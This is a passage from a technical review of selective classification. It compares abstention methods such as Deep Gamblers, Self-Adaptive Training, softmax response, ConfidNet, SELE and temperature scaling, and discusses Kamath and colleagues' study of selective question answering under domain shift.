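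Removing the abstention output causes a different problem at this ideal solution. Only one class has a nonzero stake, so rescaling the class probabilities to sum to 1 gives that class 100% whether p is 0.95 or 0.8. Trained networks don't reach the ideal solution, so only experiments can show which score ranks inputs better.

On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 2.19% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.43% for SelectiveNet and 2.89% for softmax response. But its error rate at full coverage was also lower, at 6.12% compared with 6.79% for both others. Liu and colleagues attributed the improvement more to better internal features than to the learned score. When they used a Deep Gamblers network trained on handwritten digits, softmax response rejected almost the same images as the abstention class did.

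### Self-Adaptive Training and its moving targets

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, give the network a more direct signal about when to abstain. Each training image has a target t for its labelled class, which starts at 1 and then drifts towards the network's own prediction. For selective classification, the update after each epoch is

t ← 0.99t + 0.01p_y

and the loss is

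L = −[t · log p_y + (1 − t) · log p_a]

At t = 1 this is cross-entropy. As t falls, the loss increasingly rewards abstention on that image. If the network kept giving the labelled class a probability of 0.2, t would fall to 0.49 after 100 epochs and 0.24 after 300, the full length of training. If the probability stayed at 0.98, t would remain above 0.98. The network therefore gradually stops fitting labels to which it persistently assigns a low probability.

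Training on moving targets can improve a classifier even without an abstention class. Huang and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained an ordinary ten-class network with a version of the method. The network reached 92.6% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 81.8% for standard training stopped early. On ImageNet with its original labels, accuracy rose only from 76.8% to 77.2%.

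With the abstention class, Self-Adaptive Training reduced the CIFAR-10 error rate to 1.93% at 90% coverage. At 80% coverage, its error rate was 0.67%, about the same as Deep Gamblers' 0.66%.

### The case for discarding the selector

Feng, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Better Selective Classification* that learned abstention methods work because they train better classifiers, and that the methods' selectors make the results worse.

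At full coverage, where the selector plays no part, a plain classifier was right on 85.68% of the ImageNet100 images. SelectiveNet reached 86.23%, Deep Gamblers 86.51% and Self-Adaptive Training 86.40%. The differences are small, and the Deep Gamblers figure varied by about half a point between runs, but all three methods were more accurate than the plain classifier.

They also argue that a selection head or abstention class adds parameters that can fail on new inputs even when the classifier does not. In their examples, SelectiveNet's head accepted some images on which the classifier was unsure and wrong, and rejected others on which the classifier was confident and right. Softmax response avoids this problem because it uses the same scores that determine the label. Cross-entropy training raises the score of the correct class, so a high top score should usually indicate a correct answer.

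They therefore advise training with one of these methods, then discarding its selector and ranking inputs by softmax response. If the method uses an abstention class, the developer removes that extra output and recomputes the softmax over the ordinary classes. The developer then sets the threshold on held-out data as usual. The change requires no retraining, so it also works for a system already in use.

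### The same networks with two selectors

Feng and colleagues tested this by ranking each trained network's answers twice, once with its original selector and once with softmax response. The classifier and its mistakes are identical in each comparison, so any difference comes from the ranking. The table gives percentage error rates on ImageNet100 for the original selector, then for softmax response, and in the last column for a plain classifier with softmax response.

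| Coverage | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-Adaptive Training | Plain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.44 / 7.89 | 8.42 / 8.11 | 8.80 / 8.04 | 8.96 |
| 80% | 6.00 / 4.47 | 5.21 / 4.52 | 5.20 / 4.46 | 4.99 |
| 70% | 3.38 / 2.21 | 3.30 / 2.58 | 2.71 / 2.33 | 2.83 |
| 50% | 1.05 / 0.85 | 1.55 / 1.31 | 1.18 / 0.88 | 1.08 |
| 30% | 1.04 / 0.64 | 1.09 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.60 |

Softmax response performed best in every comparison. At 80% coverage, a plain classifier with softmax response beat all three methods with their original selectors. On the 4,000 of 5,000 test images answered at this coverage, the plain classifier made about 200 errors. Self-Adaptive Training made about 178 with softmax response and 208 with its own selector. The training method therefore removed about 21 errors, but using its own selector instead of softmax response added about 30.

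The differences at very low coverage mean little, because at 10% coverage the gap between the two Deep Gamblers scores is only about one error in 500 answers. SelectiveNet's error rate at that coverage was 99% with either selector, the same as if it gave every image the same label. Softmax response didn't help because the classifier had learned almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suspect that, with such a low target coverage, the training loss lets the network ignore nearly all of its examples.

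Softmax response also did better on other datasets and architectures. With Self-Adaptive Training on Food101, softmax response reduced the error rate at 70% coverage from 4.89% to 3.52%. On Stanford Cars, the error rate at 50% coverage fell from 11.59% to 10.25% with one architecture and from 8.60% to 6.43% with another.

CIFAR-10 was an exception. At 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 0.30% with its abstention score and 0.43% with softmax response, or about 21 errors against 30. Feng and colleagues consider such differences too small to support a conclusion, but their claim that softmax response does better on all datasets and at all coverages is still too strong.

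### A small penalty on uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also added a term to the training loss:

L_new = L + β · H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

H is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same amount. Minimising H pushes the network towards whichever class it already favours, right or wrong, so the weight β on H must be small enough for the labels to dominate. Feng and colleagues used 0.01 on ImageNet100, Food101 and Stanford Cars, and 0.001 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With β at 0.01, an even split between two classes adds about 0.007 to the loss, and a split of 98% to 2% adds about 0.001.

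Entropy minimisation comes from semi-supervised learning, where it lets a network learn from training examples that have no labels. Feng and colleagues see a parallel with selective training, which gives some labelled examples so little weight that the network hardly learns from them.

On ImageNet100 at 80% coverage, Self-Adaptive Training had an error rate of 5.20%. Adding only the entropy term reduced it to 5.03%, using only softmax response reduced it to 4.46%, and combining the two reduced it to 3.90%. The entropy term seems to help mainly by making the class scores more useful for ranking, since it barely improved the abstention score.

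On Stanford Cars, the term also reduced the classifier's error rate at full coverage from 37.7% to 32.5%. On Food101, it made almost no difference at high coverage.

### Training the features for selection

If the classifier's own scores make the best selector, the next step is to improve the features behind them. In *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification*, Wu, Lyu and colleagues (2024) do this by pulling together the features of images from the same class and pushing apart those of images from different classes. They prove an upper bound on a selective classifier's expected loss, and this bound tightens as features vary less within each class.

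Their method concentrates on the mistakes that a selector needs to catch. For a training image of a cat, the positive examples are images that the network correctly labels as cats, and the negative examples are images of other things that it mislabels as cats. Let s⁺ be the cosine similarity between the cat's features and those of a positive example, and s⁻ the similarity to a negative one. The loss for each positive example is

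−log[exp(s⁺/0.1) / (exp(s⁺/0.1) + Σ exp(s⁻/0.1))]

If the cat image has a similarity of 0.9 to both a correctly labelled cat and a single mislabelled dog, the loss is 0.69. If its similarity to the dog falls to 0.3, the loss drops to 0.002. Wu and colleagues multiply this loss by the cat image's softmax response, so confident predictions have more influence, and add it to the ordinary cross-entropy. Their results on CIFAR-100 were clearly worse when they used random images from other classes as negatives.

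On ImageNet, this method was also about one percentage point more accurate at full coverage than Feng and colleagues' best system, so its better selection might have come from making fewer mistakes overall. Wu and colleagues therefore tested a version stopped after 100 epochs, when the two systems were almost equally accurate. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Coverage | Contrastive, full training | Contrastive, 100 epochs | Self-Adaptive Training with entropy term and softmax response |
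|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.26 | 27.31 | 27.27 |
| 80% | 15.76 | 16.78 | 16.83 |
| 60% | 7.55 | 8.34 | 8.45 |
| 40% | 2.95 | 3.35 | 3.77 |
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.35 |

At 40% coverage, the shortened version made about 670 errors in 20,000 answers, compared with 754 for the comparison system. Better features can therefore improve the ranking even when accuracy stays the same. The shortened version's advantage was much smaller at 80% coverage, and the comparison system did better at 10% and 90%.

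Wu and colleagues also reran the older methods, which didn't reliably produce a noticeably more accurate classifier. This weakens Feng and colleagues' first premise. On CIFAR-100, the error rates at full coverage were 27.19% for a plain classifier, 27.12% for Deep Gamblers and 26.98% for Self-Adaptive Training. On CIFAR-10, Deep Gamblers was slightly worse than the plain classifier.

The original selectors also outperformed softmax response more often in these tests. For Deep Gamblers on CIFAR-10, the abstention score beat softmax response at every reported coverage below 100%, though by small margins. On CelebA, where the task was predicting whether annotators had labelled a face attractive, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 3.86% with the abstention score and 4.35% with softmax response at 40% coverage. At 80% coverage, the abstention score had the higher error rate, at 14.36% compared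 with 13.43% for softmax response.

Wu and colleagues suggest that an abstention output is harder to learn when there are more classes. Feng and colleagues' tests on subsets of ImageNet don't fit this suggestion well. At 70% coverage, switching Self-Adaptive Training to softmax response lowered the error rate by 0.61 points with 25 classes but by 0.15 points with 175 classes.

### Where a separate selector could still help

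*Know When to Abstain* (2025) proves that softmax response is the best possible selector if, for every input, the top probability equals the chance that the answer is correct. For ranking, it is enough that a higher top probability always means a higher chance of a correct answer.

Even this weaker condition can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs are mixed, as it did for Kamath and colleagues' question-answering model. A selector that can tell the two groups apart can therefore help. Feng and colleagues did not test such a mixture, and they note that setting a threshold on held-out data assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution.

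Liu and colleagues tested Deep Gamblers on a small artificial problem with unfamiliar inputs. They trained a network to separate two overlapping clusters of points centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), then added a third cluster at (5, −5) in the test. The abstention score rejected the new cluster about as readily as points on the border between the two classes, while an entropy score rejected it only after rejecting most of the data. However, the new cluster lies on the line where the two classes are equally likely, so even a perfect classifier would give them equal probability there. A cluster at (10, 10), well inside one class's region, would have been a harder test.

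Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared the scores on real images. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 1,000; lower is better. The softmax score from Deep Gamblers is an average over 50 passes with dropout, which gives it some advantage over the abstention score.

| Test | Abstention score | Softmax, same training | Softmax, ordinary network |
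|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 88.8 | 82.3 | 93.0 |
| BREEDS, unseen subclasses | 185 | 167 | 175 |
| CAMELYON, shifted biomedical images | 218 | 273 | 143 |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with CIFAR-100 | 243 | 230 | 226 |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with SVHN | 422 | 443 | 429 |
| CIFAR-100 mixed with TinyImageNet | 291 | 327 | 321 |

The first three tests change the images but keep the classes, and softmax response from the same training was better on two of them. The last three add images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The abstention score did worse than softmax response when those images resembled the training data, as with CIFAR-100, but better when they were very different. It seems to carry some information about images outside the classifier's classes that softmax response loses. But the largest raw output of an ordinary network, taken before the softmax, did slightly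 better than the abstention score on most of the very different images, so a developer could get the same benefit without training an abstention class.

Feng and colleagues discarded three selectors, all of which had learned from the same examples as their classifiers. The classifiers may have made too few mistakes on those examples for the selectors to learn from. A selector fitted to a finished classifier's mistakes on held-out data might work even if a jointly trained one doesn't.

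## Predicting a finished model's errors from held-out data

A calibrator is a classifier that predicts whether a trained model's answer is right, so it affects which inputs the system refuses but not the answers it gives. In their survey, Hasan and colleagues found that most papers on rejection in neural networks add the rejection rule after training, though many of those rules are only thresholds on the model's own outputs.

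### Fitting a calibrator

The procedure has six steps.

1. Freeze the main model.
2. Run it on labelled examples that it never trained on.
3. Mark each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Choose features that describe each example, such as the softmax response, the other class probabilities or the network's internal features.
5. Fit a classifier that predicts the mark from the features.
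6. Rank new inputs by the predicted probability that the main model is right, and refuse those below the threshold.

The simplest choice for step 5 is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and turns the total into a probability q with a sigmoid. If c is the mark, the loss for each example is

−[c · log q + (1 − c) · log(1 − q)]

If the calibrator assigns an answer a probability q = 0.95 of being right, that answer adds 0.05 to the log loss when it is right and 3.00 when it is wrong. The fit therefore depends heavily on wrong answers that were assigned a high q.

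The version with a single feature is Platt scaling. Zollo, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration*, write it as

q = 1 / (1 + exp(w·s + b))

where s is the model's confidence and w and b are the two numbers to fit. When w is negative, as it is for any useful confidence score, q rises with s. Platt scaling therefore changes the probabilities but not the ranking, and a calibrator needs at least one more feature to improve on softmax response.

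*Useful Confidence Measures* (2022) gives an example of what the extra features could add. A ten-class model gives its top class a probability of 0.9 on two inputs. On the first, the remaining 0.1 all goes to one other class, while on the second it is spread evenly over the other nine. Softmax response is the same for both inputs, and the usual alternatives rank them in opposite orders. Entropy is lower on the first input (0.33 against 0.54), which suggests that it is safer, but the gap between the top two classes is wider on the second (0.89 against 0.80), which suggests the opposite. A calibrator can learn from past errors how much weight to give each of these signals.

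### Why the main model must not have seen the examples

Suppose a classifier gets 99.9% of its training examples right but only 90% of held-out ones. It makes about 10 errors on 10,000 training examples and about 1,000 on 10,000 held-out examples. A calibrator fitted to those training examples would have only about 10 errors to learn from, and it could be correct 99.9% of the time by predicting that every answer is right.

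The ten errors are also unrepresentative. A network that has memorised nearly all of its training set tends to miss only the examples that are hardest to memorise, such as a photograph of a cat mislabelled as a dog. Its errors on new images include many ordinary confusions between similar classes. The features differ as well. The network may be very confident about a blurred photograph of a cat that appeared in every pass of training, and much less confident about an equally blurred new one. A calibrator fitted to the training examples would learn that the network can safely answer on blurred photographs of cats.

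### ConfidNet and the probability of the correct class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, trained their calibrator, ConfidNet, to predict the probability that the main network gave to the correct class, a more detailed target than right or wrong. If the network gives 0.7 to "cat" and 0.2 to "dog", the target is 0.7 when the image shows a cat and 0.2 when it shows a dog. With K classes, a target above 1/2 always means that the network's answer was right, and one below 1/K always means that it was wrong. In between, the answer can be right or wrong, depending on the other classes' probabilities. For example, a correct class with a probability of 0.4 is the network's answer if no other class has more than 0.3, but not if another class has 0.5.

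ConfidNet takes the features from the main network's last hidden layer, passes them through five further layers and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the target. It first updates only the five new layers, then also updates a separate copy of the layers that compute the features, leaving the original network unchanged.

*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020) reports that ConfidNet had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than softmax response on both CIFAR-10 (11.78 versus 12.66) and CIFAR-100 (108.5 versus 113.2). These areas are multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over five runs.

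The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting errors, which is higher when errors tend to get lower confidence than correct answers. Softmax response scored 71.3% on CIFAR-100. Training only ConfidNet's new layers also gave 71.3%, and then fine-tuning its copy of the earlier layers raised the score to 73.6%. The original features apparently held little extra information about errors, and extracting more from the images roughly doubled the computation.

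ConfidNet normally learns from the main network's training set. Corbière and colleagues compared this with training it on a held-out tenth of the data, using the same error-detection score for both.

| Dataset and network | Fitted on training data | Fitted on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected network | 59.7% | 38.2% |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 45.5% | 31.9% |
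| SVHN | 48.6% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.6% | 73.8% |

Training the error predictor on held-out data gave much worse results on the digit datasets and made almost no difference on the other two. This is probably because of how many of the main model's errors each set contained. The MNIST networks were more than 97% accurate on both training and held-out images, so the held-out set, a ninth the size of the training set, contained no more errors than the training set and probably fewer. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 95.56% on the 45,000 training images and 65.96% on the 5,000 held-out images, which gives about 2,000 training errors and 1,700 held-out errors. Held-out data have a clear advantage only when there are enough of them and the main model is much less accurate on them than on its training data.

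Using the probability of the correct class as the target also makes training data more useful than it is to an ordinary calibrator. When nearly every answer is right, the right-or-wrong marks are nearly all 1, but the probability of the correct class still varies, perhaps from 0.99 on an easy image to 0.55 on a hard one. In Corbière and colleagues' 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, this target scored 49.9%, compared with 48.0% for right-or-wrong marks with the logistic loss. Both versions learned from training data, where errors are scarce, so the comparison doesn't show which target is better when held-out errors are plentiful.

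Another result suggests that the advantage depends on errors being scarce. Corbière and colleagues also tried dividing the probability of the correct class by the probability of the top class, which makes the target exactly 1 for every right answer. This was worse on CIFAR-10, at 48.8%, but better on CamVid, at 51.4% against 50.5%. CamVid is a set of road scenes in which the network labels every pixel and therefore makes many more errors.

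ConfidNet's target can also lead it to rank inputs wrongly by risk of error, however much training data it has. For example, a five-class model whose probabilities are exactly right might give input A probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 for two classes and zero for the rest, and input B 0.68 for one class and 0.08 for each of the other four. The best prediction under squared error is the average target, which is 0.60² + 0.40² = 0.52 for A and 0.68² + 4 × 0.08² = 0.49 for B. ConfidNet would therefore rank A as safer, although the model is wrong on 40% of inputs like A and only 32% of inputs like B. Softmax response would rank them correctly.

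### Learning the loss or the order

Franc and colleagues proposed two methods that avoid this problem. The first, which later papers call REG, fits a score s to the main model's loss on each example by minimising

(1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − s(xᵢ))²

For a group of similar inputs, squared error is lowest when s is their average loss. If the model gets three out of ten wrong, s should be 0.3. With enough data and a flexible enough score, REG therefore learns the expected loss for each input, which the optimal rule described earlier uses. For an ordinary classifier, this is the same as predicting whether its answer is right or wrong, but with squared error instead of logistic loss. REG also works when some errors are worse than others. Franc and colleagues used it on a program that locates 68 points on a face, where the loss is the distance between the predicted and true positions.

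The second method, SELE, learns only the order of the inputs, by approximating the area under the risk-coverage curve:

SELE = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓᵢ · [s(xᵢ) ≤ s(xⱼ)]

The bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Because s measures uncertainty, each error adds 1 to the total for every input that the score ranks as equally or more uncertain, including itself. In the earlier example with ten inputs, the errors were at ranks 4, 8 and 10. They add 7, 3 and 1, so SELE is 11/100, or 0.11. Moving the errors to ranks 8, 9 and 10 reduces the total to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and SELE to 0.06. The average selective risk was 0.153 in the first case and 0.065 in the second. Franc and colleagues prove that, when there are no ties, this average always lies between SELE and twice SELE.

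The bracket has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with log(1 + exp(s(xⱼ) − s(xᵢ))). A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the error's uncertainty is 2 higher than the other input's, and 2.13 if it is 2 lower. Right answers have zero loss, so they count only as inputs to compare the errors with. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples, Franc and colleagues split the data into chunks of about 500 and averaged the loss over them.

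| Method | What it learns | Loss | Examples used for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic calibrator | Whether the answer is right | Logistic | Held-out data |
| ConfidNet | Probability given to the correct class | Squared error | Normally the main model's training data |
| REG | The main model's loss | Squared error | A separate labelled portion |
| SELE | The order of the inputs by risk | Sum over pairs | A separate labelled portion |

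Franc and colleagues compared these approaches on 11 datasets of numerical features, with logistic regression as the main model. They ranked four scores on each dataset, and the average ranks (1 is best) were 1.36 for SELE, 2.36 for ConfidNet's target, 2.73 for softmax response and 3.55 for REG. SELE was significantly better than softmax response and REG, but the differences between the other pairs weren't significant. REG came last even though it has the correct target, so consistency with unlimited data doesn't guarantee a good ranking from a few thousand examples.

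On Pendigit, another set of handwritten digits, softmax response beat all three learned scores. The area under its risk-coverage curve was 0.69%, against 1.55% for SELE. The classifier was wrong on 5.3% of test examples, so the roughly 3,300 examples used to fit the score would have included only about 170 errors. The score had 170 weights, so there was roughly one error per weight, which may explain the poor result.

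A calibrator is most useful when the model's own confidence is poor. The gains were larger and more consistent when the main model was a support vector machine, which outputs a distance from a boundary instead of probabilities. On a dataset of printed letters, SELE reduced the area from 10.20 to 6.05 for the support vector machine and from 7.43 to 6.42 for logistic regression.

### Temperature scaling and the ranking

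Temperature scaling also uses held-out data, but it doesn't learn to recognise errors. It divides all the network's raw outputs, or logits, by a single number T before the softmax:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T)

Temperature scaling divides a model's logits by a number T. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The largest logit stays the largest, so the model's answers don't change. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the method as Platt scaling with one parameter. The developer chooses the T that makes the correct labels of held-out examples most probable. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) shows that, at this T, the average logit of the correct class equals the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities.

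With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap Δ between the two logits:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

A wider gap gives a higher confidence at any T, so changing T doesn't change the order of the confidences. For example, gaps of 2 and 1 give confidences of 0.88 and 0.73 at T = 1, and 0.66 and 0.58 at T = 3. The same applies to any system that outputs one number for the chance that it is right, because "right" and "wrong" are then the two classes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) confirmed in an experiment that temperature scaling left the risk-coverage curve of such a system unchanged.

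With three or more classes, the order can change, as Rabanser and Papernot show with two inputs.

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The confidence is 1/(1 + S), where S is the sum of exp(−gap/T) over the losing classes and each gap is how far that class's logit is below the top class's. The first input has two losing classes with gaps of 1 each, and the second has two with gaps of 0.1 and 3. Raising T from 1 to 3 increases both of the first input's terms from 0.37 to 0.72. The second input's terms rise from 0.90 to 0.97 and from 0.05 to 0.37. The first input therefore loses more confidence and drops below the second.

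Lowering the temperature can also change how inputs rank by confidence. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example with two images. The first has a top probability of 0.45 and another class at 0.40, while the second has a top probability of 0.40 and the other three classes at 0.20. At a temperature of 0.3, the first image's confidence rises to 0.59 and the second's to 0.77, which reverses their order. Temperature scaling is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only with two classes, although Corbière and colleagues wrote that it doesn't affect the ranking.

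*Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) uses a network to set the temperature for each input from its logits. This can reorder inputs by confidence far more freely, even with two classes. For instance, a logit gap of 2 at T = 2 gives lower confidence than a gap of 1.5 at T = 1.

### Learning a selector and a correction together

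A correction with one or two parameters can't fit every kind of input. Suppose a two-class model is 90% confident on four-fifths of its inputs but right on only 70% of those, and 80% confident on the remaining fifth but right on 95%. Temperature scaling can't raise the second group's confidence above the first's. Setting T to about 2.6 lowers the first group's confidence to the correct 70%, but it also lowers the second group's to 63%, which is 32 points too low. If the system refused the second group, its corrected confidence would match its accuracy on the inputs it answered.

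Zollo and colleagues call this approach selective recalibration. They train a selector g, which reads the main model's internal features, together with a function that corrects the confidences, usually by Platt or temperature scaling. The main model stays frozen. If bᵢ is the logistic loss of the corrected confidence on example i, and β is the target coverage, the system minimises

Σ gᵢbᵢ / Σ gᵢ + λ(β − φ)²

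where φ is again the average of the selection values. The form resembles SelectiveNet's loss, but the penalty applies to coverage above the target as well as below it. Answering fewer inputs can make calibration worse, so a different coverage in use from the one in training could spoil the result.

The method also differs in aiming to improve calibration rather than accuracy. In the example, refusing the second group improves calibration but lowers accuracy from 75% to 70%, because the system refuses the answers most likely to be correct. Zollo and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable where people act on the probabilities themselves, as a doctor might with a 30% chance of disease.

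The logistic loss only partly matches that aim, because it also rewards answers that are nearly always right. At 80% coverage in the example, the loss is 0.61 if the system refuses the whole second group, but 0.57 if it keeps that group, refuses a quarter of the first and uses the best temperature for what remains. Training would therefore favor the second system, although it is less well calibrated. Even so, in Zollo and colleagues' tests on medical images and other photographs, training the selector and the correction together consistently gave lower calibration error than training either alone or one after the other, though much of the improvement came from the correction.

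### What held-out data cost and leave out

The main model can't learn from examples reserved for the calibrator. Franc and colleagues generally used 40% of each dataset to train and tune the classifier, another 40% for the score and 20% for testing. All the scores in their comparison used the same classifier, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of leaving the classifier with less training data. Softmax response needs only a small held-out set for the threshold, so in practice its classifier could have trained on most of the score's 40% as well. Pugnana and colleagues trained the classifiers for REG and SELE on only half of the training data, which may partly explain why those methods did badly in their benchmark.

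More accurate models need more held-out data. A model with 90% accuracy makes 1,000 errors on 10,000 new examples, but one with 99% accuracy needs 100,000 examples to make as many.

Cross-fitting avoids reserving a separate set. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four, records its outputs on the fifth, and repeats this until every example has an output from a model that didn't train on it. Pugnana and colleagues describe a method that uses these outputs to set a threshold, and a developer could also use them to fit a calibrator. However, this requires training several models, and the calibrator would learn from their errors rather than the final model's.

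None of these methods trains the calibrator on errors that the model makes only on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a logistic calibrator has a feature that is 0 for every source example and 1 for every foreign one. This feature would separate the two perfectly, but in training its weight is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on the fit. If the weight starts at zero, it stays there. A larger held-out set from the same source wouldn't help.

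The calibrator will then treat foreign inputs like the source inputs they resemble on its other features. For example, a calibrator fitted to SQuAD using only softmax response would be overconfident on the other datasets in Kamath and colleagues' experiment, where answers with a softmax response of 0.6 were right far less often than on SQuAD.

Corbière and colleagues faced a related problem when they applied ConfidNet to a network that had learned to label street scenes from video-game images. They wanted to know which of its labels to trust on photographs of real streets, so that they could train a new network on those labels. They trained ConfidNet on both the video-game images and unlabelled photographs, with an extra loss that made its confidence maps look similar for both. This raised the new network's average overlap with the correct regions from 47.6% to 49.0%. Because the photographs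 were unlabelled, ConfidNet still learned about errors only from the video-game images.

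## A calibrator that also sees known out-of-distribution data

Kamath and colleagues added examples from a second distribution to a calibrator's training data, so that the data would include some of the main model's errors on out-of-distribution inputs. They then tested the calibrator on a third distribution. Earlier work on language tasks had trained calibrators on in-distribution data, and they believed theirs was the first study in language processing of selective prediction under a shift in the input distribution.

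### Five foreign datasets in twenty pairs

The main model was BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of general text and then trained further on SQuAD. Each input is a question and a passage, and the answer is a span of words from the passage. The model assigns a probability to every possible span and returns the most probable one. The probability of that span is the softmax response. An answer is correct if it exactly matches one that the dataset accepts.

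The five out-of-distribution datasets differ in their passages and questions. TriviaQA and SearchQA pair trivia and quiz-show questions with snippets from the web, while NewsQA asks about news articles. Natural Questions and HotpotQA use Wikipedia, as SQuAD does, but HotpotQA's questions require combining several facts. In each of the twenty pairs, one dataset supplied the known out-of-distribution data, and another supplied the unknown out-of-distribution data that made up half of the test data.

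In *Selective Prediction Under Domain Shift for Question Answering*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Kamath (2020) explains why it uses only the HotpotQA questions marked as hard. The calibrator's examples came from HotpotQA's training portion and the test questions from its validation portion, which has only hard questions. Without the filter, the main model was right on 60.0% of the training questions but only 44.8% of the validation questions, so the calibrator would have learned to overestimate the model's accuracy on HotpotQA.

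The calibrator was a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree puts an example through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the passage has more than 200 words, and returns the share of right answers among the training examples with the same test results. The tests could use seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the model's answer and the model's five highest probabilities for candidate answers. Logistic regression and a neural network did slightly worse.

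Kamath and colleagues fitted this calibrator to 1,600 SQuAD examples and 1,600 known out-of-distribution examples. They fitted another to 3,200 SQuAD examples, so that the two calibrators' training data would differ in kind but not amount. As a further comparison, they added the known out-of-distribution examples to the main model's training set and used the retrained model's softmax response.

### Most of the gain comes before any foreign data

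The table gives averages over the twenty pairs. The area is the one under the risk-coverage curve, multiplied by 100.

| System | Area | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD only | 19.27 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator, SQuAD and known data | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Softmax response, main model retrained with known data | 19.61 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
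| Best possible ranking, original main model | 9.64 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

At 80% accuracy, the calibrator trained with known out-of-distribution data answered 7.8 percentage points more of the questions than softmax response did. The calibrator trained only on SQuAD gained 5.4 of those points, or about 70%. The known data added the other 2.4 points, about 190 of the 8,000 test questions. At 90% accuracy, the SQuAD-only calibrator accounted for a similar share of the gain, 67%.

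Kamath and colleagues give a confidence interval for the calibrator's advantage over the retrained main model, and it excludes zero. They give none for its advantage over the source-only calibrator, the comparison that isolates the effect of known out-of-distribution data. This second advantage is an average over twenty pairs and ten random splits of the calibrator's data, so it's probably not chance. However, the pairs reuse the same five datasets, so they aren't independent.

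Even the better calibrator closed only 29% of the gap in coverage between softmax response and the best possible ranking. The coverage figures assume a threshold that gives exactly 80% accuracy on the test mixture, and a developer without labels from the unknown distribution couldn't be sure of finding it.

### How one threshold wastes familiar questions

As described earlier, a softmax response of 0.6 meant about 80% accuracy on SQuAD but only 45% on foreign questions. Suppose a system must keep its accuracy at 80% or higher and has answered 400 questions so far, 340 of them correctly. The next 200 questions all have a softmax response close to 0.6, and half of them are foreign.

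With a single threshold, the system accepts SQuAD and foreign questions in equal numbers and gets 62.5% of them right. It can accept about 114 of them before its overall accuracy falls to 80%, for a total of 514 answers. A system that can tell the two groups apart would first accept all 100 SQuAD questions, giving it 420 right answers out of 500, or 84%. It could then accept about 57 foreign questions before falling to 80%, for a total of 557 answers.

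Kamath and colleagues report how many of each system's answers were to SQuAD questions and how many were to out-of-distribution questions. Converted to question counts, the averages at 80% accuracy are roughly as follows.

| | Softmax response | Calibrator with known data |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions answered, out of 4,000 | 2,380 | 3,030 |
| Accuracy on those | 92.5% | 89.1% |
| Foreign questions answered, out of 4,000 | 1,480 | 1,450 |
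| Accuracy on those | 58.0% | 59.6% |

The calibrator answered about 650 more SQuAD questions than softmax response and about 30 fewer foreign ones. It got about as many foreign questions right. So its benefit at this accuracy came almost entirely from answering SQuAD questions that softmax response had refused.

Part of the mismatch between the datasets came from the scoring. The model saw only one answer per question in training, but SQuAD's test questions usually have several accepted answers, which makes the model look underconfident. When Kamath and colleagues accepted only one answer, softmax response was well calibrated on SQuAD, which would put its accuracy near 60% at a score of 0.6. It was still overconfident on out-of-distribution questions, so a mismatch remained, but it was smaller than the gap between 80% and 45% suggests.

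### Passage length as a clue to the source

Passage length probably explains a good part of what the calibrators gained. When Kamath and colleagues removed it from the calibrator trained with known out-of-distribution data, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. The source-only calibrator, which had passage length but not the 1,600 out-of-distribution examples, reached 53.7%.

Kamath and colleagues suggest two reasons why passage length helps: longer passages contain more candidate answers, and passage length varies greatly between datasets. A calibrator could learn from SQuAD alone that long passages are harder, and this would carry over to any dataset where the same is true. That may be how the source-only calibrator did so well on questions unlike any it had seen. To use length as a clue to which dataset a question came from, a calibrator needs known out-of-distribution data,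 and the clue works on a new dataset only if its passages are similar in length to the known ones.

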